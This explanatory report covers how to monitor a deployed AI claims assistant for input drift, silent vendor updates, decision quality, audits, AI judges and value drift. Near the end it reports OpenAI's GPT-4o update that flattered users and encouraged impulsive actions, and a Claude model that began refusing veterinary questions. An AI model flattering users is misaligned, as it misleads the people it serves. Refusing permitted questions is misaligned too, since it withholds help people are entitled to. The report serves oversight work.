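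Some researchers claim to detect concept shift without labels. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) describes a method that tracks changes in P(y | x) "vicariously". This can work only if the inputs, or something else the detector observes, also change. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) limits unlabelled detection to cases in which P(x) changes, alone or together with P(y | x). P(x) and P(y | x) may often change together. For example, once newspapers report the new law, more customers will claim for slow leaks, and an input detector could pick up the increase, but by then the assistant may have refused valid claims for weeks.

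The manager also has sources of information other than the claims. Laws and new policy wordings have publication dates, so a calendar of rule changes from the legal department would warn her before the first wrong refusal, which no statistical test on the claims could do.

### Harmless and harmful shifts

A detector that registers every change in the inputs will also register many harmless ones. Suppose that in a cold winter, claims for burst pipes rise from 10% to 25% of the total, and the assistant gets only 1% of them wrong. Its errors fall from 200 to about 183 a day. The PSI is 0.16, compared with 0.12 for the flood, so an overseer who ranked the two events by PSI would investigate the harmless one first.

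Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an alarm should depend on harm. They define the risk R as the average of some loss, such as the error rate, and call for an alarm only when

R_new > R_old + ε

where ε is the increase that the user is prepared to tolerate. If R_old is 2% and ε is one percentage point, the flood (4.7%) and the new law (5%) justify an alarm, and the winter (1.8%) does not. Their procedure allows continuous monitoring without inflating the rate of false alarms, but it needs at least some true labels, immediately or after a delay.

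Other methods use few labels or none. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to predict the missing labels and a small set of true labels to correct the resulting estimate. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses no labels and instead tracks how much models disagree about new inputs. Its guarantee holds only under assumptions about how the distribution has changed. The manager cannot check such assumptions from the claims alone, so it is better to use a label-free estimate of harm to decide where to audit than to replace the audit with it.

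The right response also depends on where a shift comes from. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) distinguish changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares a model's inputs. If the average claim suddenly grows a hundredfold, a program has probably started recording cents as dollars. The insurer should repair the program, whereas after a flood it may need to retrain the assistant or send the claims to people. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two sources generally improved estimates of the model's current performance and of the benefit of a repair.

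### Field studies in hospitals

Some of the most detailed evidence on input drift comes from medicine. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models* (2025), Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020 to simulate the deployment of a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. Their detector used no patient outcomes and applied maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to a model's outputs rather than to the raw records.

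The detector found no shift when two of the hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin blood test for heart damage. It did find one when another hospital changed how many BNP blood tests (for heart failure) and D-dimer blood tests (for clotting) it ran. The prediction model then did worse for several groups of patients. Its AUROC fell by 0.12 for respiratory diseases and, after the change in BNP tests, by 0.26 for diseases of the nervous system. Subasri and colleagues calculated their error margins by retraining the model five times, so the margins omit the chance variation from small patient groups.

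Detection also depended on the length of the comparison window. Comparing the whole COVID-19 period with earlier years showed no shift, but a 14-day rolling window revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave. A quarterly average could hide the insurer's flood for the same reason.

Monitoring performance instead of inputs can also miss changes in the data. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* examined chest X-rays from the period when COVID-19 emerged and found that performance alone was a poor proxy for drift in the images. Drift detection also depended heavily on the number of images.

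How often models get worse over time is less clear. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues, who found degradation in 91% of 128 model-dataset combinations from several fields. The review warns against reading this figure as the share of pathology tools that will degrade.

### Silent updates to hosted models

A hosted model runs on its vendor's computers, and customers send it requests through an application programming interface (API). *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects users' experience without corresponding public disclosure. The vendor might retrain the model or store its parameters at lower precision. It might also change the standing instructions, the safety filter or the rules that route requests between models, without changing the model itself.

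A silent update is none of the three shifts. The claims are the same and so are the right answers, but the assistant now turns claims into decisions differently. Input detectors are no help here. The manager can instead send the assistant the same 200 test claims every day and count the answers that change. A few will change by chance. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that the same version disagreed with itself 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. At 3%, she should expect about six changed answers a day. The test claims complement the other signals:

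| Event | Mix of incoming claims | Answers to fixed test claims | Audited errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | Changes | Same | Rise |
| Cold winter | Changes | Same | Fall slightly |
| More fraud | Changes | Same | Rise |
| Law on slow leaks | Same | Same | Rise |
| Silent update | Same | Change | Rise, fall or stay level |

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a cheaper test for models that reveal their token probabilities. The test repeatedly sends the single letter "x" and records the probabilities of the possible first tokens of the reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the test compares their averages over two periods. In laboratory trials, it detected changes as small as one step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two rival methods.

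Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints (models as served by a particular provider) every hour for more than four months. They identified 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with openly published parameters, and none were at OpenAI. No provider confirmed a change, although one they contacted said it makes changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. The figures therefore show how often outputs changed but don't measure how often decisions got worse.

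Evidence that a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same is newer and more limited. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) ran the same experiment on a dated version of GPT-4o eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June. An effect that was strong in May was zero in all eight June runs, and the paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a Claude model's answers changed between June and August 2026, and that it began to refuse two questions about veterinary cases. Anthropic's documentation says that this model's identifier refers to a fixed version. A change outside the model, such as in a safety filter, could explain the different behaviour, but outsiders cannot check this.

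Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that GPT-4's share of directly executable code fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) present this in *Test Before You Deploy* as drift without a version change, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that the study compared openly different versions. The result therefore shows how much an update can matter, as does *The Moving Target* (2026), which examined 40 steps between successive versions of open chat models. Scores on trust benchmarks moved by an average of 8.0 percentage points per step, compared with 2.2 expected from chance.

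Vendors' documentation only partly helps users detect when a model has changed. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers. All of them offered dated or otherwise versioned identifiers, but only two published a list showing which version each general name currently refers to. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten documented releases in nineteen months. No provider let outsiders verify that the model they were using was the one in the published safety evaluation.

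### Who should count an update as external?

To decide who should watch for a silent update, it is better to classify the change by who controls it and can see it coming than by where it happens. By location it is internal, because the model itself changes. The vendor chose the update and could test it beforehand, so for the vendor it is internal. The claims manager and the insurer's developers should treat it as external, like a flood or a new law, because other people cause it and they have to discover it themselves. A regulator concerned with how customers fare might treat the insurer and vendor as one system and ask why neither reported an internal change. As with Manheim and Homewood's factory inspector, the boundary between internal and external is a choice, and the organisation should record it.

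Calling the update external gives the insurer the task of testing it, which nobody might otherwise do, since the vendor tests its models on general benchmarks and has never seen the insurer's policy. It does not make the vendor answerable for the insurer's wrongful refusals. Chishti and colleagues propose that customers write down what the model must do, group their tests by type of risk, and block any update that fails. Customers can block an update only if they can choose whether to adopt it. To detect unannounced updates, the insurer has to run the tests on a schedule.

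The insurer can also make model updates an internal change rather than an external one by running a model with published parameters on its own computers, where nobody else can change it. Some hosting arrangements come close to this. Abraham and Bucknall found that one host, Replicate, identifies each deployed version by a code computed from its contents, so a customer can check that today's version is identical to the one it tested.

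## Decision quality when outcomes are late or unknown

Of the signals so far, only audited errors showed that the flood and the new law did harm and the cold winter didn't. But an error count weights all errors equally, and nobody can count errors without knowing the right answers.

### Good decisions and good outcomes

Decision quality depends on what was known at the time and how bad each kind of error would be. In *What's a Good Decision?*, a short guide for managers, Walls (2016) calls a decision good if it is logically consistent with the alternatives, information and values behind it, whatever its result.

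Suppose the assistant pays a $3,000 claim for a burst pipe. The photos match the description, the plumber's invoice looks valid, and the customer has never claimed before. Four months later, the police find that the invoice was forged. The decision was sound, but the insurer lost money. On the same day, the assistant refuses another claim because it confuses the customer with someone whose policy has lapsed. An investigator later discovers that this customer staged the damage, so the careless refusal saved the insurer money.

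Judged by accuracy once all the facts are known, the first decision was wrong and the second was right. User satisfaction measures something else, since the customer with the forged invoice was presumably happy with the service and many people whose claims the assistant rightly refuses are not.

People find it hard to ignore outcomes when they judge decisions. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that relieves pain and adds five years to life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died, although the students knew the risk in both versions. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people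 and found that ratings after good and bad outcomes differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. Even among participants who said outcomes should not count, the difference was 0.64.

Outcomes can still be useful evidence. As Baron and Hershey point out, an outcome may hint at what the decision-maker knew, and the outcomes of a series of similar decisions show whether the estimated probabilities were right. One forged invoice reveals little about the assistant, but if 5% of the invoices it considers almost certainly genuine turn out to be forged, its estimates are wrong.

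### Errors with different costs

A cost-weighted loss gives each kind of error its own price:

Loss = C₁ × wrongful payments + C₂ × wrongful refusals

*Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli et al., 2025) uses this form, plus a constant for the cost of correct decisions. Suppose a wrongful payment costs $1,000 and a wrongful refusal costs $5,000, including the hardship to the customer. If the assistant's 200 daily errors are 150 wrongful payments and 50 wrongful refusals, the loss is $400,000. Reversing those two counts doubles the loss to $800,000 but leaves accuracy at 98%.

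A less accurate system can be the better one if its errors do less harm. Lombardo and colleagues give an example with 100 cases, 20 of them positive, in which a missed positive is nine times as bad as a false alarm. A classifier that never raises an alarm is 80% accurate but misses all 20 positives. Another, with 5 misses and 30 false alarms, is only 65% accurate. If each miss counts as nine false alarms, the first classifier's errors add up to 180 and the second's to 75.

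In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show that using accuracy as a measure assumes both kinds of error are equally bad. In criminal sentencing, this would mean counting wrongful imprisonment the same as wrongful release. They used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them.

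Costs also determine what the assistant should do with a single claim. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the rule of choosing the option with the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability that a claim is valid, and suppose that referring the claim to a handler costs $50 in staff time and always leads to the right decision.

| Option | Expected cost | Cheapest when |
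|---|---|---|
| Pay | (1 − p) × $1,000 | p is above 95% |
| Refer | $50 | p is between 1% and 95% |
| Refuse | p × $5,000 | p is below 1% |

If p is 90%, paying has an expected cost of $100, twice that of referring. An assistant that pays such claims makes a poor decision each time, even though it will be right nine times out of ten. If the probability is calibrated, an auditor can establish this from the file without waiting for the outcome.

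The costs are often uncertain. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) describes a missed case of syphilis as 10 to 100 times as costly as unnecessary treatment. Flores and colleagues recommend averaging the loss over the plausible range instead of picking one figure. The manager's comparison doesn't need a precise figure, because 150 wrongful payments and 50 wrongful refusals are the cheaper mix whenever a wrongful refusal costs more than a wrongful payment.

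### Why the truth is often missing

It took four months to discover the forgery, and in that time the assistant decided more than a million other claims. Some outcomes are never observed. A lender learns whether an applicant will repay a loan only if it makes the loan, as *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) explains. This is the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces the term to a 2017 study of bail by Lakkaraju and colleagues. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released.

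Suppose the assistant pays 8,000 claims a day, refuses 1,200 and refers 800. Repair bills and inspections may later expose a mistake in a paid claim, but a refused claim usually produces no further evidence unless the customer protests. If wrongful refusals rose from 50 to 250 a day, the record of paid claims would not show the increase. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites research on the same problem in lending, where tests on approved applicants misrepresented an algorithm's accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

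De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections, such as giving extra weight to paid claims that resemble refused ones, often fail even when the records contain everything the decision-maker saw. For example, if the insurer refuses every claim for a slow leak, there is no paid slow-leak claim to give weight to. Unrecorded information makes the problem worse. When human decision-makers know things that are not in the data, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can derive only a range of possible results.

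Differences between decision-makers can partly make up for missing outcomes, according to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023). If claims are assigned to strict and lenient handlers more or less at random, the outcomes of claims that lenient handlers paid indicate what would have happened if strict handlers had paid some of the claims they refused. A single assistant that applies the same rule to every claim doesn't provide this variation.

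The insurer has an advantage over the lender because an expert can settle afterwards whether a policy covers a damaged ceiling. The answer does not depend on what the assistant decided. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) likewise treats labels assigned by human annotators as independent of the decision. An audit can therefore find wrongful refusals that no later event would reveal, although it may miss a forged invoice.

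### Random audits

To estimate an error rate p to within a margin d, an auditor needs about

n = z² p(1 − p) / d²

randomly chosen claims, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For a 2% error rate and a margin of one percentage point,

n = 1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01² ≈ 753

The insurer's daily audit of 500 claims has a margin of 1.2 points, and a week of audits (3,500 claims) has a margin of 0.5 points. The formula is approximate and gives a symmetrical interval. If auditors find 15 errors in 750 claims (2%), a more exact calculation gives a range of about 1.1% to 3.3%.

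A random sample of 750 would contain only about 90 refusals, about four of them wrongful. That is too few to show whether the most expensive kind of error has become more common, so the manager should sample refusals separately and weight each group by its share of all claims when she calculates the overall rate.

An audit relies on a random sample and an accurate auditor. The sample isn't random if staff skip long files or claims in other languages. When errors are rare, even a few mistakes by the auditor can noticeably inflate the reported error rate. An auditor who finds every real error, but also wrongly faults 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions, would report a rate of about 3% instead of 2%. Outcome bias can cause such mistakes, so auditors should see the file as it was when the assistant made its decision and not be told what happened next.

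### Estimates from confidence alone

Human audits are slow, so developers have looked for ways to estimate accuracy without new labels. The simplest is to use average confidence as the accuracy estimate, which failed in the flood. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) refines this by calibrating confidence separately for each class of output, which would help if the assistant were overconfident about refusals but not about payments. The paper's most accurate estimates came from combining several confidence scores.

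Another method, importance weighting, reuses old labels. Leest and colleagues describe how it gives more weight to past cases of types that have become more common. Suppose old audits included enough flood claims to show that the assistant gets 20% of them wrong, compared with 2% of other claims. When flood claims rise to 15% of the total, the estimated error rate is 0.15 × 20% + 0.85 × 2% = 4.7%, which is correct. But the method assumes that the right answer for each claim has not changed. After the new law on slow leaks, it would still give 2%, while the true rate is 5%. It also can't estimate the error rate for flood claims if the old audits contained none.

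A shift in the inputs can make a model's own outputs misleading, so *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines them with the predictions of a separate, general-purpose model. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) notes that a model can be consistently confident while predicting only a few of the possible classes, and recommends also tracking how varied the predictions are. If refusals jumped from 12% to 30% of the insurer's claims while confidence stayed at 98%, the manager would have good reason to order an audit.

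### AI judges

An AI judge is a language model that someone instructs to assess another model's output. It can read all 10,000 claims a day, but its raw count is not the error rate. Sensitivity is the share of wrong decisions that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of right decisions that it passes. If e is the true error rate, then

flagged = sensitivity × e + (1 − specificity) × (1 − e)

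and solving for e gives

e = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 600 of 10,000 decisions (6%), with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. Then the estimated error rate is e = 0.01 / 0.75, or about 1.3%. Of the 600 flagged decisions, about 107 are wrong and 493 are false alarms.

This correction is very sensitive to the specificity. The same reading would imply an error rate of zero if the true specificity were 0.94, and 2.6% if it were 0.96. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), applying the correction to AI judges on one benchmark produced impossible accuracies, above 100%, in 30 of 35 cases.

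*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives when a corrected judge gives more precise estimates than people alone, if both methods use the same number of human labels. When the assistant's error rate is 2%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must exceed 98% on both, which makes it about as accurate as the assistant. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on chatbot answers, met this condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

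How well judges agree with people varies a good deal by task:

- In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), the correlation between a judge's scores and human ratings was 0.86 over 432 samples, and 0.96 for the most precisely defined concepts.
- In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a judge that compared research reports agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time. The test covered just ten pairs of reports.
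- *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reviews known faults, such as preferring the answer in a certain position or the judge's own writing. It describes a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with human ratings.

The 58% is also a reason for caution about audits, since there may be no single right answer for an auditor to find. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that nobody can take a judge's reliability for granted. Most of this evidence is about the quality of written answers, so it gives little indication of how well a judge would find 200 bad decisions among 10,000 claims.

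A judge's error rates can also change with the model it assesses. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions, where Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same sensitivity and specificity for both models put it 33 points behind, and the true difference was well outside its confidence interval. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. For the insurer, sensitivity and specificity measured on one version of the assistant may therefore not hold for the next. Fiedler advises evaluators to measure both for each model and to weaken their claims when the figures are low or differ much between models.

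### Combining a few human labels with many machine ones

Prediction-powered inference uses human labels to correct a judge directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proved that it gives valid confidence intervals whatever model makes the predictions. For an error rate, the estimate is

judge's rate on all claims + (human rate − judge's rate) on audited claims

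Suppose the judge flags 6.0% of all claims. In a random audit of 750 claims, it flags 48 (6.4%), while people find 12 errors (1.6%). The judge overstates the error rate by 4.8 points on the audited claims, so the estimate for all claims is 6.0% − 4.8% = 1.2%.

An inaccurate judge can make this estimate less precise than the audit alone. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adds a weight, λ, that determines how much the judge counts:

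human rate on audited claims + λ × (judge's rate on all claims − judge's rate on audited claims)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 gives the plain audit. The best value for the insurer's judge is about 0.2, which gives an estimate of 1.6% − 0.2 × 0.4% ≈ 1.5%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased.

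The methods differ considerably in precision. The margins below assume a true error rate of 2%, 753 randomly chosen human labels, and a judge that reads so many claims that only the human labels limit precision.

| Method | Margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Human audit alone | ±1.0 points |
| Judge corrected for sensitivity and specificity | ±2.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±1.6 points |
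| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | ±0.9 points |

The judge improves the margin only slightly, because most of its flags are false alarms. A more accurate judge would save more human work.

Both ways of correcting the judge can fail when the human labels are out of date. Suppose the insurer keeps using December's labels after the new law raises the error rate to 5%. A judge that has been given the new law and is as accurate as before would flag 8.75% of claims. The correction for sensitivity and specificity still gives 5%, but prediction-powered inference with λ at 1 gives 4.25%, because it subtracts the amount by which the judge overstated the rate in December. Lee and colleagues demonstrate this bias in simulations. If the judge has not been given the new law, it still flags 6.5% of claims, as in December, and both methods give 2%. A fresh random audit would reveal the change in either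 case.

### Appeals and overrides

Appeals come from people with a strong reason to look for mistakes, and a successful appeal usually identifies a wrongful refusal. To infer a trend from appeals, the manager has to assume that the share of wrongly refused customers who appeal stays constant. If 20% appeal, 50 wrongful refusals lead to ten successful appeals. If a new letter makes the appeal form harder to find and the share falls to 10%, the same number of wrongful refusals leads to only five, and the assistant will seem to have improved. Customers who struggle with the language of the letter may appeal less often than others, which would hide errors that affect them. Hardly anyone appeals a payment they should not have received, so appeals reveal few of those errors. Successful appeals therefore work best as a minimum count of wrongful refusals and a source of cases to investigate.

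An override occurs when a handler reverses the assistant's decision. Overrides are a good measure of errors only if handlers review a representative set of decisions and reverse just the wrong ones. Suppose they open 400 claims a day, mostly large ones, and reverse 20. That 5% override rate is little evidence of the error rate among the thousands of claims nobody opened. A fall in overrides could mean that the assistant has improved or that handlers have stopped checking. The manager could test whether handlers are still checking by adding claims with known errors to their queue and counting how many they catch.

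Human decisions are more informative where experts consistently agree. De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed using such agreement to fill in missing outcomes. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a version of this in simulations modelled on a child maltreatment hotline, where outcomes were known only for the cases staff chose to investigate. Combining expert decisions with observed outcomes gave the best predictions in every setting except the one where the method was known to fail. But experts can agree and still be wrong. If all the insurer's handlers learned the wrong rule on slow leaks from the same manual, they will uphold the same wrongful refusals every time, and the override rate for those claims will be zero.

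## Value alignment: measuring departure from the values a system should serve

Calling a decision an error and assigning it a cost requires a judgement about what matters. A refused customer would probably put the cost of a wrongful refusal above the insurer's $5,000, while a shareholder might put it below. Value alignment depends on such judgements, so it is a relation between a system, a set of values and the people who hold them. Describing an assistant as "95% aligned" is incomplete without naming the values and the people who hold them.

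*Desired behaviors* argues that a gap between a model's training objective and its later behaviour becomes a misalignment once people judge the results against a value. For example, a language model learns to predict the next token on a web page, while its users want helpful and safe answers. *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling* describes alignment as guiding AI systems towards behaviour consistent with society's expectations, and stresses that it is hard to decide where to guide them as well as how.

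### Four changes that look alike

Suppose a panel of customers reads 500 refusals each quarter and marks those that breach the company's written fairness standard. One quarter the share rises from 5% to 10%, which is too much to put down to chance. Any of four events could have caused the rise:

- The assistant's behaviour moved. It now refuses claims with missing receipts that it used to refer to a person.
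- The panel's values moved. The standard asks for "reasonable" proof, and since the flood the panel no longer thinks it reasonable to demand receipts from people whose papers washed away.
- The written rule moved. The company added that customers must get a second chance to send documents, so refusals that used to pass now count as breaches.
- The measure was wrong from the start. The panel used to read the assistant's own summaries, which left out customers' explanations, and now it reads the full files.

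To find the cause, the claims manager can rerun the assistant on its fixed test claims. She can also ask the panel to rescore last quarter's refusals, changing one thing at a time.

| What changed | Answers to fixed test claims | When last quarter's refusals also score 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Change | Never |
| Values | Same | Under the old standard, from the old summaries |
| Written rule | Same | Only under the new standard |
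| Measure | Same | Only from the full files |

The comparison works best if the same people sit on the panel both times, because new members with different views would look like a change in values. Several causes can also operate at once, and their remedies differ. If the panel's values have changed, the assistant may need correcting even though its behavior has not changed. If the measure was wrong, the manager also has to correct her earlier reports, which understated the problem.

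### Tracking the right reasons

The literature on meaningful human control, which began with debates about autonomous weapons, gives a more exact account of what it means for a system to fit someone's values. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) builds on two conditions from the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must have a proper technical and moral understanding of it.

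They compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury rises and falls with the temperature but stays still when only the humidity changes. Similarly, someone who accepts a new job only when it pays more is tracking money, whatever they say about the work.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues present tracking as a condition for design, but it also suggests a test for the insurer. The manager takes 100 claims and changes one detail in each. If she adds that the customer missed the deadline because he was in hospital, the assistant should become more lenient. If she rewrites a fluent letter in clumsy English, the decision should stay the same. About 3% of answers change by chance, so she should expect about three changed decisions among 100 rewritten letters. Fifteen changed decisions would be good evidence that the assistant responds to the customer's English.

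High agreement with human decisions doesn't show that a system tracks the values it should serve. If most customers who write clumsy letters also have weak claims, an assistant that penalises clumsy English will agree with the handlers most of the time. It will go wrong when a customer with clumsy English has a strong claim. Paired tests can reveal the problem before many such customers turn up.

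Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also propose that designers define a "moral operational design domain". In automated driving, an operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as road types and weather, in which the automation is designed to work. The moral version adds the values and social norms that the system must respect. The insurer might specify that the assistant may decide ordinary property claims, but never a claim that involves a death. The insurer can then count how often the assistant decides a case outside its domain.

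### Rule violations and gaps between groups

Rule violations are the easiest alignment signal to collect. A program can count refusals of claims above $20,000, refusals without a stated reason, and refusals sent before anyone asked for the missing document. The manager also needs to know how many claims each rule applied to, since five breaches among ten large claims are far worse than five among a thousand. The count covers only rules that somebody has written down and turned into a check.

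Comparing groups can reveal unfair treatment that no rule covers. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 daily claims come from customers who write in a second language, and the assistant wrongly refuses 50 claims a day.

| | Second-language customers (1,000 claims) | Other customers (9,000 claims) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5 wrongful refusals (0.5%) | 45 (0.5%) | 50 |
| After | 25 wrongful refusals (2.5%) | 25 (0.3%) | 50 |

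The daily audit of 500 claims includes only about 50 from second-language customers, too few to show the difference. A week of audits includes about 350, and among these the difference raises the expected number of wrongful refusals from about two to about nine.

A gap in all refusals would be weaker evidence, because second-language customers might hold cheaper policies with more exclusions. Counting only wrongful refusals avoids this problem but relies on the judgment of auditors, who may share the assistant's bias. Paired letters that differ only in language avoid both problems, but the cases are invented.

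### Repeating the same scenarios

Giving a system the same test scenarios over time can show a change in its values if the scenarios involve a choice between values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used this approach to find out when language models acquire their values in post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on raw text into an assistant. They chose 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion, and put them to the models at intervals during training. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

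They computed two measures for each topic and stance:

drift magnitude = average probability of the stance at the end − average probability at the start

drift time = training steps until the stance comes close to its highest or lowest point / all training steps

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, changed values quickly. On immigration, a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters became more neutral by 0.38 when trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and reached that level after 9% of the training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, became more supportive by 0.15 but hardly more neutral (0.01). Each dataset leaned the same way as the change it produced. Bhatia and colleagues classified 72.3% of the sampled WildChat examples as neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples as supportive. Developers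 normally use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so they can change a model's values without meaning to.

The next stage, preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that it causes little or no drift with standard datasets, because the two answers usually differ in style and seldom in values. In their own figures, however, support on climate change rose by 0.20 under one algorithm and 0.27 under another, the latter more than two-thirds of the 0.38 rise from fine-tuning. When they built a dataset whose paired answers took opposite stances, the DPO algorithm raised support on immigration by 0.53, while PPO, which penalises departures from the earlier model, barely changed it. They cite a 2026 follow-up by Engels and colleagues on Google's Gemini models, which found that fine-tuning also determines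 much of a model's safety behaviour.

The insurer can apply the same measures to its own dilemmas. It might write 50 versions of a late claim from a customer who was in hospital. If the assistant refuses 10% of them before an update and 40% afterwards, the drift magnitude for refusal is 0.30. This measurement is informative if the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in use and its developers have not trained it on those 50 claims.

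### Values in real conversations

In *Values in the Wild*, Anthropic researchers Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied the values that the company's AI assistant, Claude, expressed in ordinary use. They took a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answers required interpretation as well as facts. They defined a value as any normative consideration that appeared to guide an answer, and used a Claude model to list the values in each conversation.

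The result was a catalogue of 3,307 values. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, "professionalism" in 22.9% and "transparency" in 17.4%. Claude supported the user's values in 42.7% of conversations and resisted them in 5.4%. Both percentages are out of a total that includes conversations in which the user expressed no values. When users did express values, Claude supported them about two-thirds of the time and resisted them about 8% of the time. Strong resistance mostly occurred when people asked for harmful or unethical content.

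Rare value labels such as "dominance" and "amorality", which mostly appeared in about 0.01% of conversations, led the researchers to possible jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). Ambiguous patterns are harder to use. When Claude supported a user's values, it expressed one of the same values in 20.1% of cases, but Huang and colleagues leave open whether this was appropriate responsiveness or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

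Human reviewers judged that the extracted values accurately represented the conversations 98.8% of the time. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet both extracted the values and wrote most of the answers, so it may be biased towards finding the qualities that its own training emphasised. Because the method needs real conversations, it can't be used before release. The study also covers only one week, so it doesn't measure drift.

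To use this as a feedback signal, an overseer would have to repeat the analysis and allow for changes in what people ask, since the values Claude expressed depended strongly on the task. Suppose the insurer's assistant expresses sympathy in 40% of its replies to flood victims and 5% of its other replies. If replies to flood victims go from almost none to 15% of the total, the overall share of replies expressing sympathy rises from 5% to about 10%, even though the assistant treats each type of claim as before. The manager should therefore compare replies about flood claims only with earlier replies about flood claims.

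### The GPT-4o sycophancy case

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the signals the company had before the release.

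Most of the signals were favourable. Results on the standard test sets, including those for behaviour, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new model while others kept the old one, and compared ratings, preferences and usage patterns. The users who tried the update seemed to like it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who had spent time talking to the model, warned that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't name sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, discouraged it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive figures, despite the testers' impressions.

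OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

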